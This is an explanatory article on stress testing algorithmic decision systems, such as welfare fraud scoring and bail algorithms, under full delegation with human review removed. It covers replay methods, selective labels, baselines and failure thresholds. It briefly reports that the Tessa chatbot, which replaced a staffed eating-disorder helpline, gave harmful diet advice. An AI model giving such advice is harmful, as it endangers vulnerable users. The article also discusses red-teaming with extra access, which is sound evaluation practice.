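# Stress testing algorithmic decision systems under full delegation of decisions

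## What full delegation means and why auditors test it

A full-delegation stress test examines what would happen if an algorithmic decision system made every decision itself. An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, recommends or decides in individual cases. The term covers a simple points formula as well as a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task step by step. Many of these systems officially advise people or work under their review. Under full delegation the system's output becomes the decision in every case, and nobody reviews or overrides it. (An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output.)

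Auditors use full delegation as an extreme benchmark but rarely propose it, and the law forbids it in some fields. They test it because agencies often defend their software by pointing to the person who has the final say. It is hard to judge how much that person contributes while they are still involved in the decisions, so auditors work out what the software would do alone and compare.

### From advice to full delegation

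An office that screens claims for a welfare benefit might use software that compares each application with the eligibility rules and past claims, and flags those that look ineligible. At the lowest level of delegation, the flag is advice to a caseworker, who reads the file and decides. At the next level, the software drafts a decision on every claim, and a caseworker approves or overrides it before the letter goes out. The office may then let letters go out immediately, with a caseworker stepping in only when something looks wrong. Under full delegation, the software refuses the claims it flags without a caseworker's involvement.

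*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) treats degrees of automation as a spectrum and illustrates it with a model that sorts hospital patients for emergency care. Under review, a nurse checks the model's output before anyone acts on it, while under full automation the model's category directly bars the patient from care. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) divides the spectrum into four levels. It places automated lending and fraud detection below the top level, "human-out-of-the-loop", as long as people can override the decisions afterwards, and at the top level if they can't.

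*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, most prominently the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and twelve explicitly let the affected person request human review of a decision. A decision can therefore be solely automated in law even if a human can review it on appeal. Full delegation in the strict sense removes that appeal too, so it goes further than those twelve policies permit.

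An office's official level of delegation can also differ from its level in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a real benefits tool whose entry in an algorithm register describes it as decision support, with the caseworker having the final say. That safeguard could fail if a caseworker comes to rely on the tool because it seems objective, stops questioning it, and refuses benefits to someone who qualifies. The study reasons through this failure but does not measure how often it happens. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue more generally in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that review under pressure or at high volume can become a formality. They ask whether the reviewer has the time, information and incentive to contest an output.

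Staff cuts can also lead to full delegation. A survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), described three fictional welfare offices in turn: one where trained officials decide, one where AI processes every application, and one where layoffs have left too few staff to correct the AI. Governments have also removed human reviewers deliberately, as Michigan did with its system for detecting unemployment fraud. In Australia, officials once matched tax records against welfare records to find discrepancies, and staff reviewed a subset of them before concluding that anyone owed money. From 2015, a discrepancy triggered a letter without staff review, and recipients who failed to respond incurred a debt. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces many of the resulting errors to the assumption that people earn their income evenly over the year.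 This assumption did the most harm to people with irregular earnings.

### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

Developers usually judge a system on a test set, which consists of past cases that they didn't use to build it and whose correct answers they know. Errors come in two kinds. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, such as an eligible claim that it marks as ineligible. A false negative is a case it wrongly fails to flag, such as an ineligible claim that passes.

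A single accuracy number can hide a rise in wrongful refusals, as some invented figures show. The office tests its software on 1,000 claims, 800 of them from eligible people. The software flags 40 eligible claimants and passes 20 ineligible ones, so it is right 94 percent of the time. Caseworkers then review every claim. They approve 25 of the 40 eligible claimants the software flagged, but they refuse 10 eligible people it had passed. They refuse 5 of the 20 ineligible claimants it passed, but they approve 12 ineligible claims it had flagged. With review, the office makes 52 errors instead of 60, and its accuracy is 94.8 percent. Removing the caseworkers lowers accuracy by less than one point but raises wrongful refusals from 25 to 40.

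Human reviewers do catch errors, including some that no test set contains. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault fed wrong inputs to the model, so some of the displayed scores were wrong for a time. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, against about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations supported the workers' judgment. Investigators opened cases for more than half of the underrated families they visited in that band, and for 15 percent of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They could also look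 up the correct records themselves and had learned the job before the tool arrived, advantages that other reviewers may lack.

The same literature also documents reviewers who make decisions worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system even when available information contradicts it. It produces omission errors, when a person misses a problem because the system raised no flag, and commission errors, when a person acts on a mistaken flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people who have seen a system err ignore it even where it outperforms them. Overrides can also differ by race. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's work on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

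Some information never reaches the software. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in another child-protection agency, whose tool estimated each child's risk of removal to foster care from past welfare records. The score did not take into account the caller's present allegation. The agency chose this design partly to keep workers diligent, and the workers could see the allegation themselves. They also had to apply legal rules on which reports require an investigation, and those reports do not always have high scores. Software acting alone would have decided without the allegation and, in some cases, would have violated the legal rules.

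A system can predict correctly and still be a bad guide to action. In the mid-1990s, developers built a model to identify pneumonia patients at high risk of dying, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. It rated patients with a history of asthma as low risk. Doctors recognised that fewer asthmatic patients died because hospitals admitted them at once and watched them closely. The rating was correct under existing practice, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed these patients. Caetano and colleagues credit human oversight early in the project with preventing that.

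### What past records leave out

The most direct way to study full delegation is replay, in which auditors run the system over past cases and treat its outputs as if they had been the decisions. Some outcomes are missing, however, because the past decision prevented anyone from seeing them, a problem called selective labels. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. The child-protection data have a similar gap. When workers did not investigate a child whom the model ranked among the riskiest, auditors can learn from hospital records what happened without a visit, but not what a visit would have changed.

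When outcomes are missing, auditors can still compute bounds, which are the lowest and highest values of a quantity that the data and stated assumptions allow. Suppose the benefits software would have approved 100 claimants whom caseworkers refused, and nobody knows how many of them were eligible. Between 0 and 100 of those approvals would have been wrong, and any narrower range needs an assumption. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses bounds because its experiment has no group of cases in which the AI decides without human input.

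Records also come from particular times and places. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it later decides. For example, software built on claims from years of steady employment may later decide claims during a recession. Extrapolation means drawing conclusions about cases or conditions that the data do not cover. An auditor who has records only of salaried claimants extrapolates when judging how the software will treat the self-employed. Caetano and colleagues note that during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers trained diagnostic models on data from one hospital or one type of equipment, and people wanted to use the models at other hospitals or with other equipment, where their performance was unclear. If every record comes from an office with caseworkers, judging how the software will perform under full delegation is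 also extrapolation.

Removing those caseworkers also means that an error can affect more people. A careless official affects only the cases they handle, while a fault in software that decides every case can affect every claimant at once, with no front-line staff left to notice that the letters look odd. Over time, a system's decisions also affect the people and data it deals with later, which is called feedback. For example, if a police force sends officers where software predicts crime, they will make arrests there, and those arrests then support the next prediction.

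### Scenario and forecast

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, while a scenario specifies a "what if" whose consequences an analyst works out without claiming that it is likely. The IPCC's *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) draws this distinction for climate research, and the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* draw it for the recession that supervisors use to test large US banks.

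A stress test evaluates a system under deliberately severe conditions to show where and how it fails. Engineers sometimes use a computer to find those conditions. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), for example, searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure such as a collision. In a full-delegation test, the auditor sets the severe condition by hand, removing the reviewer from every case. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to test this way, arguing that evaluators should treat advanced AI systems as decision-makers rather than predictors and compare the whole range of outcomes that different decision policies produce.

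Auditors have to choose how severe a scenario to test. For its National Risk Register, the UK's Cabinet Office describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning its worst plausible form after analysts discount highly unlikely variations. Caetano and colleagues want organisations to go further and consider the worst conceivable harm to an individual, even if it is extremely unlikely. Full delegation meets the Cabinet Office's standard in a benefits office that is shedding staff, but hardly does in the agency that Grimon and Mills studied, where state law required teams of workers to make the decision. Grimon and Mills still worked out the algorithm-only case because it let them estimate what the workers' judgement added.

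Another reason to test full delegation, even when nobody expects it, is that several causes can lead to it. Layoffs, backlogs and habit can each make human review ineffective, and an auditor who tests how the office performs without effective review does not need to forecast which one will. Similarly, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) acknowledges that officials cannot predict exactly how risks will unfold, and describes preparing for consequences that many risks share.

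The result still depends on the baseline, which is the arrangement auditors compare with full delegation, usually people alone or people advised by the system. In the invented benefits office, suppose that caseworkers without software used to refuse 60 eligible claimants per 1,000 claims. The software alone refuses 40, which is better than that baseline but worse than the 25 refused when caseworkers review the software's decisions. Both comparisons are correct, but a report that gives only one can mislead.

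### The names of the method

The method has no single name, so its literature is scattered. Grimon and Mills write of "algorithm-only" decisions, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compares "AI-alone" with "human-alone" and "human-with-AI" decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn of the risks of "full automation", a phrase also applied to simulations. Lawyers speak of "solely automated" decisions, and researchers who let language-model agents work without a supervisor describe unsupervised or autonomous trials. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "AI delegation" to mean that a person adopts an AI recommendation with little independent checking. This falls short of full delegation because a human still makes the decision, at least formally.

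### Two questions

The tests measure the effects of removing the human and of making conditions harder. To isolate the effect of removing the human, an auditor compares the reviewed office with the delegated one on the same claims. The auditor can then test harder conditions by keeping the arrangement the same and, for instance, substituting recession claims or corrupting the input data. An auditor who makes both changes at once and reports only the combined result cannot tell which one caused the damage.

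The answers can also depend on each other. In Allegheny County, the workers' independent judgement mattered most where the model's inputs had failed, so a comparison using only clean data would probably have understated what the county would lose by removing the workers.

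## How a full-delegation scenario is built

An auditor building a full-delegation scenario makes a series of choices, each of which can change how harmful the software looks. In an invented example, a benefits office uses software to screen claims for fraud. The software flags 1,000 claims, of which 560 are fraudulent and 440 are honest. Reviewers check every flagged claim before the office imposes a penalty, and they clear 350 of the honest claims and 50 of the fraudulent ones. That leaves 600 penalties, of which 90 (15 percent) are wrong. Under full delegation, the office would penalise all 1,000 flagged claimants without review. It would catch 50 more frauds, but 440 of its penalties (44 percent) would be wrong.

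These figures assume that the auditor knows the truth about every claim. Real records have gaps, so the auditor would have to replace some of the figures with bounds.

### The decision and the people it affects

The auditor first writes down what the software will decide. "Detecting fraud" is too vague, because a flag might delay a payment, stop it or trigger a fine, and a mistaken flag does different harm in each case. In the invented office, a penalty stops the benefit and adds a fine. The auditor also notes which claims the software will handle, since results for new applicants may not hold for long-term recipients.

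The next step is to list the people whom errors could harm. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes one method, the Ethical Matrix, which the auditing firm ORCAA developed. Auditors ask each affected group how the system could fail it, then make the groups the rows of the matrix and their answers the columns. They rate each cell by how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how severe it would be. A red cell means that someone could suffer grave harm or that the system could break a hard constraint such as a law. In the article's example, a payments company's software blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customer's account. Wrongly flagging a transaction is a major problem for the customer and a moderate concern for the company, while missing a fraud harms the company but does not concern honest customers.

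In the benefits office, honest claimants might need two rows, because a mistaken penalty may cause people without savings to miss the rent, while others can wait it out. The ratings also depend on the level of delegation. A mistaken flag is a nuisance if a reviewer clears it within days, but it may need a red cell if nobody will review it.

### From a score to a decision rule

Fraud software often produces a score, which an office has to turn into a decision. A threshold rule penalises every claim that scores above a fixed value. A top-share rule penalises a fixed number of the highest-scoring claims, such as the top 1,000. Offices with a fixed budget for investigations tend to use a top-share rule, and they can keep the same number after they stop using investigators.

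In an ordinary year the two rules can pick out the same 1,000 claims, but they give different results if fraud halves, from 700 claims to 350. Suppose the software still catches 80 percent of frauds and still flags 4.7 percent of honest claims. Under the threshold rule, the office penalises 280 fraudulent claimants and about 457 honest ones, so about 62 percent of its 737 penalties are wrong. Under the top-share rule it still penalises 1,000 people, although only 350 committed fraud. Even software that ranked claims perfectly would produce 650 wrong penalties, and this software would produce between 650 and 720. An auditor who models the threshold rule when the office uses the top-share rule would therefore understate the harm.

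### Removing reviewers, appeals and fallbacks

The auditor can simulate removing the reviewers simply by counting every flag as a penalty. This adds 400 penalties, of which 350 fall on honest people, or seven for every additional fraud the office catches.

Whether to keep appeals is a separate decision. Suppose the office drops its reviewers but keeps an appeals desk, and a quarter of the wrongly penalised claimants appeal and win. The desk corrects 110 penalties, and 330 of the remaining 890 (37 percent) are wrong. Strict full delegation removes the desk as well. An auditor can remove the safeguards one at a time to measure how much each contributes, but the results depend on the order. With reviewers in place, the desk would correct only 22 or 23 penalties at the same appeal rate, so it appears far more valuable once the reviewers are gone.

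A fallback is whatever takes over when the software cannot decide or works badly, such as a manual queue or a telephone line. The auditor has to state what happens without one. For instance, if the software cannot read a claim, the office might pay it, refuse it or leave it waiting. Organisations sometimes remove a fallback and introduce its replacement at almost the same time. In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association closed a helpline that employees had staffed for over 20 years and that nearly 70,000 people had used in 2022, intending a chatbot called Tessa to take over. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the association took Tessa down the same month, amid controversy over screenshots of it giving harmful diet advice.

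Counting errors in this way does not show how an organisation would cope with them. Van Loo, in *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), distinguishes modelling a threat from testing the response to it, and compares the two to a cardiologist's blood analysis and treadmill test. The fraud figures model the threat. To test the response, the auditor could give the office's managers a batch of mistaken penalties and measure how long they take to notice and reverse them without caseworkers.

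### The baseline

The choice of baseline can also distort comparisons between offices. A second office might run the same software on identical claims but have weaker reviewers, who leave 300 wrong penalties instead of 90. Full delegation adds 350 wrong penalties in the first office and 140 in the second. The software behaves identically in both, so the whole difference comes from the reviewers. A ministry that compared only the increases might conclude that the second office had the safer software.

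Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, found a similar illusion in economic scenarios. The study used two language models to write recession scenarios for the G7 countries and measured how far growth in each departed from the International Monetary Fund's projection. In the scenarios from OpenAI's model, Italy's economy shrank by about 3 percent and the American economy by about 2 percent. By the study's measure, however, the United States appeared to suffer most and Italy least, with growth averaging 4.10 and 3.51 percentage points below projection, because the Fund had expected the American economy to grow faster.

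Ratios can be distorted in the same way. Soleimani converted the recessions into losses on an investment portfolio and compared them with three standard estimates of what the portfolio could lose in a bad quarter. The same losses were 3.94 times one estimate and 2.43 times another. In the fraud example, "almost five times as many wrong penalties" and "350 more wrong penalties" describe the same result, and readers need the two counts, 90 and 440, to judge either description.

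### Ordinary and extreme conditions

The auditor then chooses the operating conditions for the software. A useful range includes an ordinary year, a year with a surge of claims and outdated records, and an extreme case in which the software receives corrupted income data.

Van Loo traces stress testing to sixteenth-century engineers, who wanted to know whether a structure would break in a storm or an earthquake. Bank supervisors now run stress tests every year. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks against a severe global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points, to 10 percent, with heightened stress in property and corporate debt markets. Supervisors call this the "severely adverse" scenario. The Federal Reserve enters the scenario and the banks' data into models it has developed or selected, and projects each bank's losses, revenue and capital.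 In the June 2026 results, it estimated that the banks could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses and continue lending. *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* gives every bank's lowest projected capital ratio, such as 9.2 percent for Wells Fargo and 15.3 percent for UBS Americas.

Auditors of decision software can borrow several features of this design. All the banks face the same recession, so their results are comparable. The supervisor writes the scenario and controls the models, which makes it harder for a bank to choose conditions it knows it can survive. Van Loo warns that agencies left to design their own stress tests often design them in ways that hide their failures. The results also help determine how much capital the Federal Reserve requires large banks to hold. A benefits office that writes its own scenario, runs it and files the result has none of these protections.

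An auditor can also ask a language model to write the severe cases, but still has to decide how severe they should be. In the revised version of a study that includes OpenAI model runs from August 2026, Soleimani examined 2,420 scenarios and found that their severity came mainly from the designer's prompt. Each of 30 prompt templates described one kind of crisis and included a suggested range for the loss of growth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna produced average losses within 0.2 points of the middle of each range, even though the prompt included an instruction not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the model's recessions became 1.6 percentage points milder. The ten most severe scenarios for the main portfolio all came from a single template, about financial contagion from emerging markets.

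Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, followed the suggested ranges less closely. This is weak evidence of independent judgement, because in 90 percent of its scenarios the changes it stated contradicted its own figures. Soleimani concludes that people should set the severity and use language models to fill in the story and the affected industries. The study covers two compact models and one kind of scenario, and a stronger model might calibrate severity better. An auditor who uses a language model for fraud cases should still publish the prompt, since a phrase such as "a severe but realistic failure" may determine the result.

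### RCP8.5, a benchmark that many read as a forecast

People can misinterpret an extreme scenario after it is published, as happened in climate research with RCP8.5. This pathway, published in 2011, assumed that global carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100 and coal use would grow fivefold. It was at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world with no additional climate policy, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, May 2026). Its designers meant it as a worst case, but many people presented it as "business as usual". The paper attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers, who turn assumptions about population, technology and policy into emissions, and the climate scientists, who use those emissions to calculate warming.

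Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the RCP8.5 emissions pathway. *Emissions* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020) urged researchers to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) defended the pathway later that year, arguing that it matched total emissions so far and would remain useful for measuring physical climate risk, especially in the near and medium term. Critics replied that, by the same method, two newer, lower-emission pathways fitted the near-term totals much better than the updated version of RCP8.5. Part of the disagreement concerned the time horizon. A pathway can match the emissions of its first 15 years and still be far too high for 2100, so the defence was stronger for planning a sea wall for 2040 than for describing the end of the century.

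RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, are no longer among the scenarios for the next report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. They replace the two scenarios with a High scenario, with emissions "as high as plausible" in a world that rolls back its current policies. They attach no probabilities to any scenario and describe plausibility as a subjective judgement that changes over time. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the High scenario leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5. Harvey (2026) reports in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* that scientists also retired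 the most optimistic scenario.

President Trump responded to the change with "GOOD RIDDANCE" and claimed that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. This new misreading treats the worst case as a failed forecast. The opposite error is to credit climate policy with the whole difference between RCP8.5 and the new medium scenario, about 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues attribute roughly 0.7°C to real progress, because they compare today's path with the average of the old no-policy scenarios rather than the highest. They also warn that severe warming remains possible, since the climate may respond more strongly than the central estimate and emissions continue to cause warming after 2100.

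Readers can easily mistake a full-delegation result such as "44 percent of fraud penalties would be wrong" for a prediction about next year, or dismiss it as a false alarm if the office keeps its reviewers. An auditor can reduce this risk by stating the condition in the same sentence as the number, and by dating the judgement that the scenario is plausible so that others know when to revisit it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that defence planners also work from plausible scenarios before agreeing on how probable they are.

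### Cases and attacks from outsiders

An auditor may not know which conditions are hardest for the people subject to the software's decisions. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that affected groups choose the test cases themselves. Activists, journalists, expert witnesses or individuals each assemble a set of examples that reflects their concerns. The software passes a set if it reaches a score fixed in advance, and it counts as fair only on the sets it has passed. The paper proposes asking of every fairness claim, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

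Lopez-Paz and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer answered that the tool satisfied a different definition of fairness. Lopez-Paz and colleagues complain that the two sides debated metrics and hardly discussed the cases, which came from one county in Florida. A tool that met either definition there could fail to meet it in another state.

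In the benefits office, an association of seasonal workers might submit honest claims from people with three employers in a year, while the fraud unit submits schemes it has already uncovered. Some groups can keep their cases private so that the developer cannot tune the software to pass them, but developers repair errors more slowly when they cannot see them. If the software wrongly flags 30 of the association's 100 claims, it has a weakness, but the result cannot show how often seasonal workers in general will be wrongly flagged, because the association picked the cases. Groups with opposing interests may also submit sets of cases that no software could pass together. A group with no organisation behind it may submit nothing, which is one reason statisticians also search the data for the subgroup a system treats worst.

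Fraudsters add a different difficulty because they adapt to the software. Auditors can hire a red team, testers who play the attacker, but a real attacker may have more time and a stronger motive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for giving red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a system with looser ones. It also recommends keeping the testers separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

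For the benefits office, the auditor could show the testers the scoring formula and let them submit as many trial claims as they like. If they still cannot get a fraudulent claim through, a fraudster who has to guess the formula probably can't either. If they succeed, the office learns of a weakness but not how soon a real fraudster would find it, so the auditor has to report the testers' extra access along with the result. The weakness matters more under full delegation, because a trick that works once will keep working if no reviewer is there to notice that the claims are similar. Even well-equipped testers can only try attacks that somebody has imagined, and according to MIT Sloan Management Review, there is no accepted standard for when they have done enough.

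### Measures and the failure line

The auditor should choose the measures before seeing any results, because the choice of measure can make the same scenario look alarming or harmless. When fraud halves under full delegation with a threshold rule, the share of penalties that are wrong rises from 44 to 62 percent. The number of wrong penalties barely changes, from 440 to about 457, and an honest claimant's chance of being penalized stays at 4.7 percent. An office that chose its measure after seeing these results could truthfully report that honest claimants were no worse off.

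A failure line is the value at which the auditor will judge that the system has failed. MIT Sloan Management Review distinguishes fixed limits from relative ones, such as a rule that companies must act if their gender pay gap exceeds the industry average. It also describes a draft Colorado regulation that would require life insurers to compare denials and prices across races while allowing for factors such as age, tobacco use and policy type. Insurers would have to investigate further if the differences were both statistically significant and substantial. The regulator had to decide beforehand which factors could legitimately explain a difference, because no statistical test can determine that.

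Suppose the benefits office agrees that it has failed if more than 25 percent of its penalties are wrong. Under full delegation, 44 percent are wrong, so the office fails, but managers cannot learn from this how close they are to the limit today. They can find out with a reverse stress test, a banking term for a test that starts from a failure, such as the bank running out of money, and works back to the conditions that would cause it.

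The office can calculate how much review it needs to stay within the 25 percent limit. Let *r* be the share of flagged claims that reviewers check, and assume that they pick claims at random and clear the same proportions as before. The office then imposes 1,000 − 400*r* penalties, of which 440 − 350*r* are wrong. The wrong share equals 25 percent when *r* is 0.76, so the office fails once its reviewers check fewer than 760 of the 1,000 flagged claims, well before full delegation. Managers planning to cut a third of the review staff can check their plan against that number.

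The same method works for conditions outside the office's control. With every flagged claim under review, fraudulent claims would have to fall from 700 to about 383 before a quarter of the penalties were wrong. Neither calculation shows how likely the failure is, but each identifies a quantity the office can monitor.

### One assumption at a time

The auditor also calculates the case in which fraud halves and the reviewers stay, to separate the effect of removing the reviewers from the effect of the fall in fraud. The table assumes that the system uses a threshold rule and that reviewers clear the same percentage of honest claims, and the same percentage of fraudulent claims, as before.

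| | Reviewers check every flag | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 700 fraudulent claims | 90 of 600 penalties wrong (15%) | 440 of 1,000 wrong (44%) |
| 350 fraudulent claims | about 93 of 348 wrong (27%) | about 457 of 737 wrong (62%) |

Removing the reviewers adds 29 percentage points in an ordinary year, and halving fraud adds 12 if the reviewers stay. Making both changes adds 47 points, six more than the sum of their separate effects. An auditor who changed only one assumption at a time would miss those six points.

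Changing one setting at a time shows which assumptions need justification. Soleimani did this with the portfolio calculation. Leaving the 2008 financial crisis out of the market data changed the estimated losses by less than 0.2 percent, and moving the interest-rate baseline by one percentage point changed them by about 6 percent. The assumed fall in share prices for each point of lost growth mattered much more. Raising it from 2 to 5 percent increased the estimated losses from 3.5 to 4.6 times the ordinary estimate. Soleimani tried to estimate this setting from US data, but the result was unusable, so it remains an assumption.

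In the fraud example, the doubtful assumption is that the software keeps catching 80 percent of frauds when fraud halves. Clumsy fraudsters may give up first, which would leave those who are hardest to detect. If the software caught only half of the remaining 350 frauds, the office would impose 175 correct penalties and about 457 wrong ones, and the share of penalties that are wrong would rise from 62 to 72 percent.

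## Replaying past cases with the human decisions removed

An auditor can replay past cases using the software's outputs as the decisions, which takes few resources and puts nobody at risk. But the records contain only the results of the decisions officials made, so the auditor has to estimate what would have happened wherever the software would have decided differently.

Past cases can lack outcome data in two ways. With selective labels, the past decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as when a judge jails a defendant. In other fields, everyone has an observed outcome, but only under the option that was chosen. An agency knows whether a refugee it sent to Denver found work there, but not whether the same person would have found work in Atlanta.

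### Three ways round a missing outcome

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) replayed job applications to a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters there read résumés and choose whom to interview, and the company learns only about the people it interviews. The study tested two screening algorithms. One picked the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired. The other also favoured applicants it was uncertain about, to learn from them.

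Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways. First, they looked at applicants the company had interviewed and found that those with high algorithmic scores were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' own preferences had almost no relationship to who was hired. Second, they used the outcomes of interviewed applicants to estimate those of similar applicants the company had turned away. They estimated that the company would hire 32 percent of the people chosen by the first algorithm, 27 percent of those chosen by the second, and 10 percent of those chosen by the recruiters.

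The stand-ins are misleading if recruiters notice something important that the data omit. The study could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot quality that the data omit, the applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better later than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did not. This result is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same résumé information as the algorithms.

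Some results of a replay hardly depend on missing outcomes. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 percent of the recruiters' choices, 4.2 percent of the first algorithm's and 24.3 percent of the second's. Li and colleagues could count these people directly, so the shares are more reliable than the hiring rates. Human interviewers still made the final decision, so the hiring rates measure only how well the software found people whom those interviewers would like.

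### Bail decisions in New York

Bail is a harder case because judges meet the people they decide about. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In the main sample, judges released about 74 percent of defendants before trial, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

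The algorithm consisted of many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. It used the defendant's charge, record and age, but not race or gender. The release rule released defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, until it reached a chosen release rate. Judges who jail more people will see fewer missed court dates even if they choose whom to jail badly, so the algorithm's choices can be fairly compared with the judges' only at the judges' own release rate.

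If the rule released defendants at the same rate as the judges, the predicted number of missed court dates fell by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the rule could jail 41.9 percent fewer people while keeping missed dates at their existing level. The study reported that the rule could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

Some of the evidence uses only observed outcomes. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56 percent missed court and 63 percent were arrested again. The algorithm had identified this very risky group using information that was available to the judges.

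The headline figures are estimated less directly, because the rule would release some people whom judges jailed. For these people, Kleinberg and colleagues used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed someone for a reason missing from the file, such as a threat in the courtroom, which would make the released defendants a poor substitute.

To get round this, the study compared lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so both groups saw similar defendants. In an invented example, lenient judges release 850 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released miss court. Strict judges release 750 of another 1,000, and 95 miss court. The auditor takes the 850 people the lenient judges released and lets the algorithm jail 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 missed court, the algorithm has 750 releases and 80 missed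 dates, compared with the strict judges' 95. The auditor knows every outcome because the algorithm considered only people the lenient judges had released.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm also beat the stricter judges in this kind of comparison, which is good evidence that it would choose better when deciding whom else to jail. But under full delegation, the algorithm would also release people whom even lenient judges jailed. Suppose that 690 of its 750 releases are people the lenient judges also released, and the other 60 are among the 150 they jailed. If 65 of the 690 missed court, the total could be anywhere from 65 to 125, because nobody knows what the other 60 would have done. The algorithm could therefore do better or worse than the strict judges, whose total was 95. If the 60 missed court at the same 20 percent rate as similar defendants who were released, the total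 would be 77, well below 95. The comparison between judges cannot confirm that assumption for people whom no judge released.

### What the judges saw and what they wanted

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, divide the information that judges have and an algorithm lacks into useful information, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, and noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. Kleinberg and colleagues found signs that noise dominated in New York. They built a second model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and its choices led to better results than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever influenced the judges beyond the recorded facts seemed, on average, to make their decisions worse.

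That average can hide large differences between judges. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed New York bail decisions and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a lower bound, other judges may make such mistakes too. Rambachan found that an algorithm improved on the status quo when it replaced judges in the kinds of cases where they made these mistakes. This supports delegating some decisions to an algorithm, but not necessarily all of them.

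Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates. A judge who jails a defendant with a low risk of missing court may fear that the defendant will hurt somebody. An algorithm that ranks defendants only by their risk of missing court would count that decision as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other outcomes, including violent crime, and reported gains on those as well, but a replay can only assess aims for which there is recorded data.

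The New York algorithm was also more advanced than the tools courts use. Most deployed risk tools rely on older statistical methods, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who found only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A court that delegated its decisions to one of these tools might not see the gains found in New York. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the wider literature comparing algorithms with judges mixed. Researchers have since run a randomised bail trial in Wisconsin, which avoids some of the guesswork of a replay.

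### Job programmes in Germany

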